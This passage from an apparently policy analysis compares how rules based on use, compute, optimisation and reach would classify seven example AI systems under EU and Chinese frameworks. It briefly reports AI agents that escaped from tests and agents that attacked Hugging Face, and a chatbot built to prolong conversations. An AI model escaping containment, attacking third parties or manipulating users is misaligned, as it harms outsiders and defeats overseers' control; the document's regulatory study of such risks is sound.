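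Counting linked actions is manageable when one company controls all the agents, since its software already assigns the work. It is much harder when a travel agency's agent hires a translation agent from another firm, which then calls a third. Osogami suggests that agents working together without a central controller should report their actions to each other. Each company would have to trust the others' counts, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to underreport. He offers no solution for agents that end up working together by chance, without knowing it.

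## The same systems sorted under each rule, and rules that combine them

A system can belong in the strictest class under one rule and in no special class under another. Four simple rules show how easily this happens:

- Use: the AI Act's high-risk list includes the system's intended purpose.
- Capability: the system runs on a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- Optimisation: the system chooses its own actions to raise a score, and nobody approves them one by one.
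- Reach: the system affects at least 45 million people in the EU each month.

The first two rules come from the AI Act. The reach rule uses the threshold from the Digital Services Act (DSA) but applies it to any AI system, not just platforms and search engines. No law contains the optimisation rule, which is a crude version of the researchers' proposals on autonomy and goal-directedness. To keep the comparison simple, all four rules apply as soon as a system exists, without the usual exemptions for research and testing.

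"Yes" means that a rule puts the system in its strict class. The figures for users and training compute are invented.

| System | Use | Capability | Optimisation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Yes: hiring is on the list | No: small, narrow model | No: a recruiter makes the choice | No: 200,000 applicants a year |
| Chess engine | No: games are not on the list | No: can only play chess | Yes: plays to win, and nobody approves its moves | No: 10 million players |
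| Very large video feed | No: entertainment is not on the list | No: can only rank videos | Yes: ranks automatically for engagement | Yes: 100 million viewers |
| Companion chatbot | No: companionship is not on the list | No: small model | Yes: tries to prolong conversations | No: 3 million users |
| General-purpose coding agent | No: its provider excludes all listed uses | Yes: 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes: works alone until its code passes the tests | No: 5 million users |
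| Protein-design model | No: protein design is not on the list | No: not general-purpose | No: answers one request at a time | No: a few thousand users |
| Powerful agent used only inside its developer | No: writing software is not on the list | Yes: 10²⁶ operations | Yes: runs experiments for days to raise a score | No: 2,000 staff |

Suppose that the six systems other than the chess engine all deserve extra checks. The use rule flags only the CV screener, the capability rule flags two of the six, and the reach rule flags only the feed. The optimisation rule flags four, but it also produces the only false alarm, the chess engine.

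These counts are not error rates, because the seven systems were chosen so that the rules would give different results. A list of seven tools for hiring, lending and marking exams would make the use rule look nearly perfect. The optimisation rule would do much worse on an ordinary sample of software, since spam filters and thermostats also pursue a target without human approval. The reach rule has no false alarms here only because the list lacks a harmless product with a huge audience.

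The counts also depend on which systems are dangerous. Feeds have small measured effects on the average adult, and some researchers doubt that current biological models add much to the real risk. If the feed needs no extra checks, the reach rule flags it wrongly and identifies none of the dangerous systems.

### Where the rules disagree

Only the use rule classifies the CV screener as hazardous. The hazard comes from how much a job matters to an applicant, which model size and audience size don't reflect. The optimisation rule leaves it out because a recruiter makes the final choice, even if she reads only the top ten of 400 applications.

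None of the four rules measures how well a system's objective fits what people want. Only the optimisation rule covers the companion chatbot, but it would also cover a rival whose developer rewarded it for leaving people less lonely a month later. Sorting by reach has the same limitation with the feed, since a platform that switched from ranking by watch time to ranking by what users say they want would stay in the same class.

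The two agents get the same results in every column, although one has millions of customers and the other has none. The reach rule misses both. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that wasn't using them, so an agent can affect many more people than use it, and nobody can count those people in advance.

The protein-design model is the only system on which all four rules agree, and they all leave it out.

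### Ways to combine rules

A law can put a system in the strict class if it meets any one of several conditions. The video feed then qualifies through its reach and the coding agent through its training compute. China's 2024 framework on AI safety proposed a rule of this kind. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, it would have required registration for systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, and also for systems in specific industries. The coding agent would probably have had to register because of its capacity, but the feed only if its industry was on the list. The drawback is that each added condition produces more false alarms.

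Requiring a system to meet every condition has the opposite effect. If the strict class required both high capability and wide reach, the feed would be excluded because it is narrow, and the coding agent because it has only 5 million users. The method works better when the conditions describe parts of the same hazard. For example, a law could limit the strict class to systems that are strong optimisers and can affect the outside world, which would exclude the chess engine but include the coding agent.

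The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed tiers that become stricter as a system combines more of three features: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The coding agent has a good deal of all three, so it would face some of the strictest rules. The feed lacks generality and would be in a lower tier. The institute presents lighter treatment of narrow, relatively low-risk systems as an advantage. This makes sense if the main worry is losing control of an AI, but a narrow system like the feed can still harm people, for example by keeping a teenager awake.

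Applied to the seven systems, the combinations give these results:

| Condition for the strict class | Caught, out of six | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four rules | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of use, capability and reach | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At least two of the four rules | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All four rules | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Adding the optimisation rule to the other three captures the companion chatbot, but has the drawback of including the chess engine. Outside this small list, it would also include the spam filters and thermostats.

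Another method is to use a cheap test to decide which systems need a full risk assessment. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and each assessment costs €100,000. Assessing them all would cost €1 billion. If the test selects 600 systems, including 90 of the dangerous ones, the assessments would cost €60 million, but nobody would assess the other ten dangerous systems.

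For the feed, assessors could use a threshold of 45 million users as the screen, and might then study how late at night teenagers stay on it. For the coding agent, they could screen by training compute and then check which files it can delete and which websites it can reach. Two agents running on the same model could then fall into different classes because only one can delete a customer's data.

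Companies can use this method internally. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil with one grade for what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and another for how much it may do, from A1 to A5. The first grade limits how high the second can be. An advanced coding agent is at C4, so it could qualify for A4, where people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps. Reviewers can then choose a lower level based on the risk of the particular use. At A3, a person supervises, and the agent's actions generally need approval or must be reversible. An agent that saves changes to a code repository meets that condition because someone can undo them, but one that generates and runs commands for a chemical plant does not.

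The scheme suits feeds less well. A recommender recognises patterns and returns results when somebody opens the app, which resembles the lowest levels, C1 and A1. At A1, Zheng and colleagues assume that an error affects a single request and that whoever made the request can correct it. A feed's harm may build up over thousands of requests, none of which looks like an error.

### A Chinese draft that joins use, capability and autonomy

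On 15 July 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft national standard for grading AI applications. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, explains that it classifies an application by three things:

- the setting, such as finance or healthcare;
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously;
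- the system's capability and autonomy.

An assessor then judges how likely and how severe the risks are, and assigns one of five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major". If different parts of the assessment point to different levels, the strictest applies, which combines a risk assessment with the principle that any one trigger is enough. A coding agent for school projects might look harmless in its setting but still be assigned a high level because it works alone for hours.

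The draft could also give a feed a high grade, since its five areas of risk include "cognition". But China's idea of a harmful influence may differ from Europe's. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

They also describe a 2025 framework from the same committee that grades risk by a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of that application. Scale is not one of the three dimensions in China Briefing's account of the draft, though an assessor could consider it when judging severity. The committee is accepting comments until September 2027. Standards of this type are usually recommendations, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws.

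Some company schemes combine even more features. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents that companies build for their own use on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, control over other agents, and data sensitivity. One dimension, which none of the four simple rules measures, is whether an agent's actions are isolated, form a chain, or feed back continuously into later ones. A feed that learns from its viewers' reactions would get the highest score on that dimension.

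### Tiers that change during a system's life

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting advanced AI by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. The memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for a fairly insignificant harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable.

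Besides a system's capability, the assessors would consider who might misuse it, how skilled those people are, and how likely they are to defeat its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to supply some of this information, such as what malicious groups can do.

A developer would classify the coding agent several times:

1. Before training, it would forecast the agent's abilities from the planned compute, data and design. If the forecast was high, it would have to protect the model against theft from the start.
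2. During the main training run, it would test unfinished versions to check the forecast.
3. After that run, it would test the model again, and once more after the later training that shapes its behaviour.
4. After release, it would reassess the agent if better tools made it more capable or the threats changed.

Under the last step, the agent could move up a tier when criminals find a new way around its safeguards, even if its developer has changed nothing. None of the four simple rules accounts for this. The early forecasts are less reliable for models specialised in fields such as biology, and for models that improve when given more time to reason.

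The memo also recommends safety buffers, which should be larger in higher tiers and when measurement is poor. Suppose a tier allows at most a 1% chance of serious harm, and testers estimate the agent's risk at 0.7% but could be off by 0.5 percentage points. The true risk could be 1.2%, so the agent goes into the tier above.

The developer could get the agent back into the lower tier by making it safer. A regulator might let the developer choose any precautions that reduce the risk enough, or might require particular ones whatever they cost. The first approach encourages developers to find cheaper precautions, but it depends on good estimates of how well they work. Caputo and colleagues think requiring particular precautions may be better while the science of making those estimates is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

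Expected harm is closer to what lawmakers care about than purpose, compute or reach, but it involves more guesswork. The memo concedes that the severity of losing control of an AI is hard to estimate, and that damage to the information environment seems inherently hard to quantify. For such harms, it suggests writing scenarios and checking how much of each has come true. This could help with assessing a feed's effects on politics, though the proposal doesn't cover narrow systems like feeds.

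Companies have the expertise and access needed to estimate the risks, but a developer racing to release a product has a reason to find its own risk acceptable. The memo therefore argues that the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept.

### Europe's combination of two laws

Together, the AI Act and the DSA already sort systems by use, capability and reach, but they consider capability only for general-purpose models and reach only for online platforms and search engines. Of the seven systems, the strict classes clearly cover the CV screener, the feed and the model inside the coding agent. They do not cover the companion chatbot or the protein-design model, and the internal agent's status is disputed.

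The DSA may apply differently to different parts of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the decision rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It is still unclear how far the strictest duties extend to ordinary chats in which the model doesn't search the web. There is a precedent for excluding those chats, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

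A teenager who asks ChatGPT to look up the news is therefore using a function that these duties will cover, but the duties may not apply when she confides in it. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway as a "related system", because the DSA requires a company to consider systems connected to the designated service. The AI Act's capability tier covers the model behind both functions, but it is aimed at large-scale risks from the model's abilities. Both assessments could easily miss a lonely user's dependence on a chatbot.

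Classification can also depend on whether a system is being researched or used. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the agents that escaped from tests. The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

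*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission has a reasonable argument that a developer who can't contain a model hasn't assessed its risks properly. But if the lawyers are right, a model that would be in the strictest class once on sale could be unclassified while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

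### Costs, delays and evasion

The rules also differ in who must measure what, how soon the classification is known, and how easily a company can move its product to a lower class without reducing the hazard.

| Rule | Who measures what | When the answer arrives | A way to change the class but not the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Provider describes the purpose; officials read its materials | Before sale | Exclude the listed uses in the manual |
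| Training compute | Developer counts operations | Before or during training | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Capability tests | Developer or outside evaluators test the model | During or after training | Avoid looking for dangerous abilities |
| Autonomy | Developer logs actions and approvals | During testing and use | Add an approval button that people click without reading |
| Optimisation power | Developer compares outcomes with and without the system | After a trial | Choose a baseline that makes the effect look small |
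| Reach | Company counts monthly users | After the audience has grown | Divide the audience between two apps |

Use and compute are the easiest criteria to measure, and they allow a system to be classified early. But a provider can evade a use-based rule by excluding the use on paper, and it loses little by doing so unless many customers wanted the product for that use. Evading a compute threshold is harder because training a smaller model takes more work and may sacrifice some ability, though this can make the product slightly safer.

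Measuring a feed's optimisation power would take much more work. A company can see within days how much its ranking raises watch time, but finding out whether the extra watching hurts people takes far longer. Even Meta's three-month election experiments could have missed the effects of using the feed in earlier years.

A system's users are easy to count, but classification based on that count can come late. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, 2.7 times the DSA's threshold, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission spent ten months deciding whether a chatbot could be a search engine, and the strictest duties start only in January 2027. Most of this delay came from deciding what type of service ChatGPT was, so a rule that applied to every AI system would have been faster.

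Companies report their own user numbers (PPC Land, 2026), so regulators need a way to check them. Even so, a threshold based on reach is hard to avoid honestly. A platform with 100 million users would have to lose more than half of them to fall below 45 million. Its feed would be just as hazardous for each remaining user, but the total harm would probably fall a good deal.

Changing a product to reach a lower tier can be evasion, but it can also make the product safer. China Briefing advises companies to design products and human oversight around the grade they want, since rebuilding an application later would cost more. If a company removes an agent's permission to delete files, it may get both a lower grade and a safer agent. A rule works best when the cheapest way to satisfy it also reduces the hazard. The Commission's draft test for chatbots and elections comes close to meeting this standard,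 because it depends on how the chatbot behaves.

How a law combines its rules also affects how easy it is to evade. If the strict class covers agents that are either highly capable or highly autonomous, adding an approval button to the coding agent doesn't change its class, because its training compute still qualifies it. If the class covers only agents that are both, the button may be enough to get it out. A screen followed by an assessment is harder to evade this way as long as the screen uses something like compute or reach, because the agent still gets assessed, and the assessors can check whether anyone reads its proposals before clicking the button.
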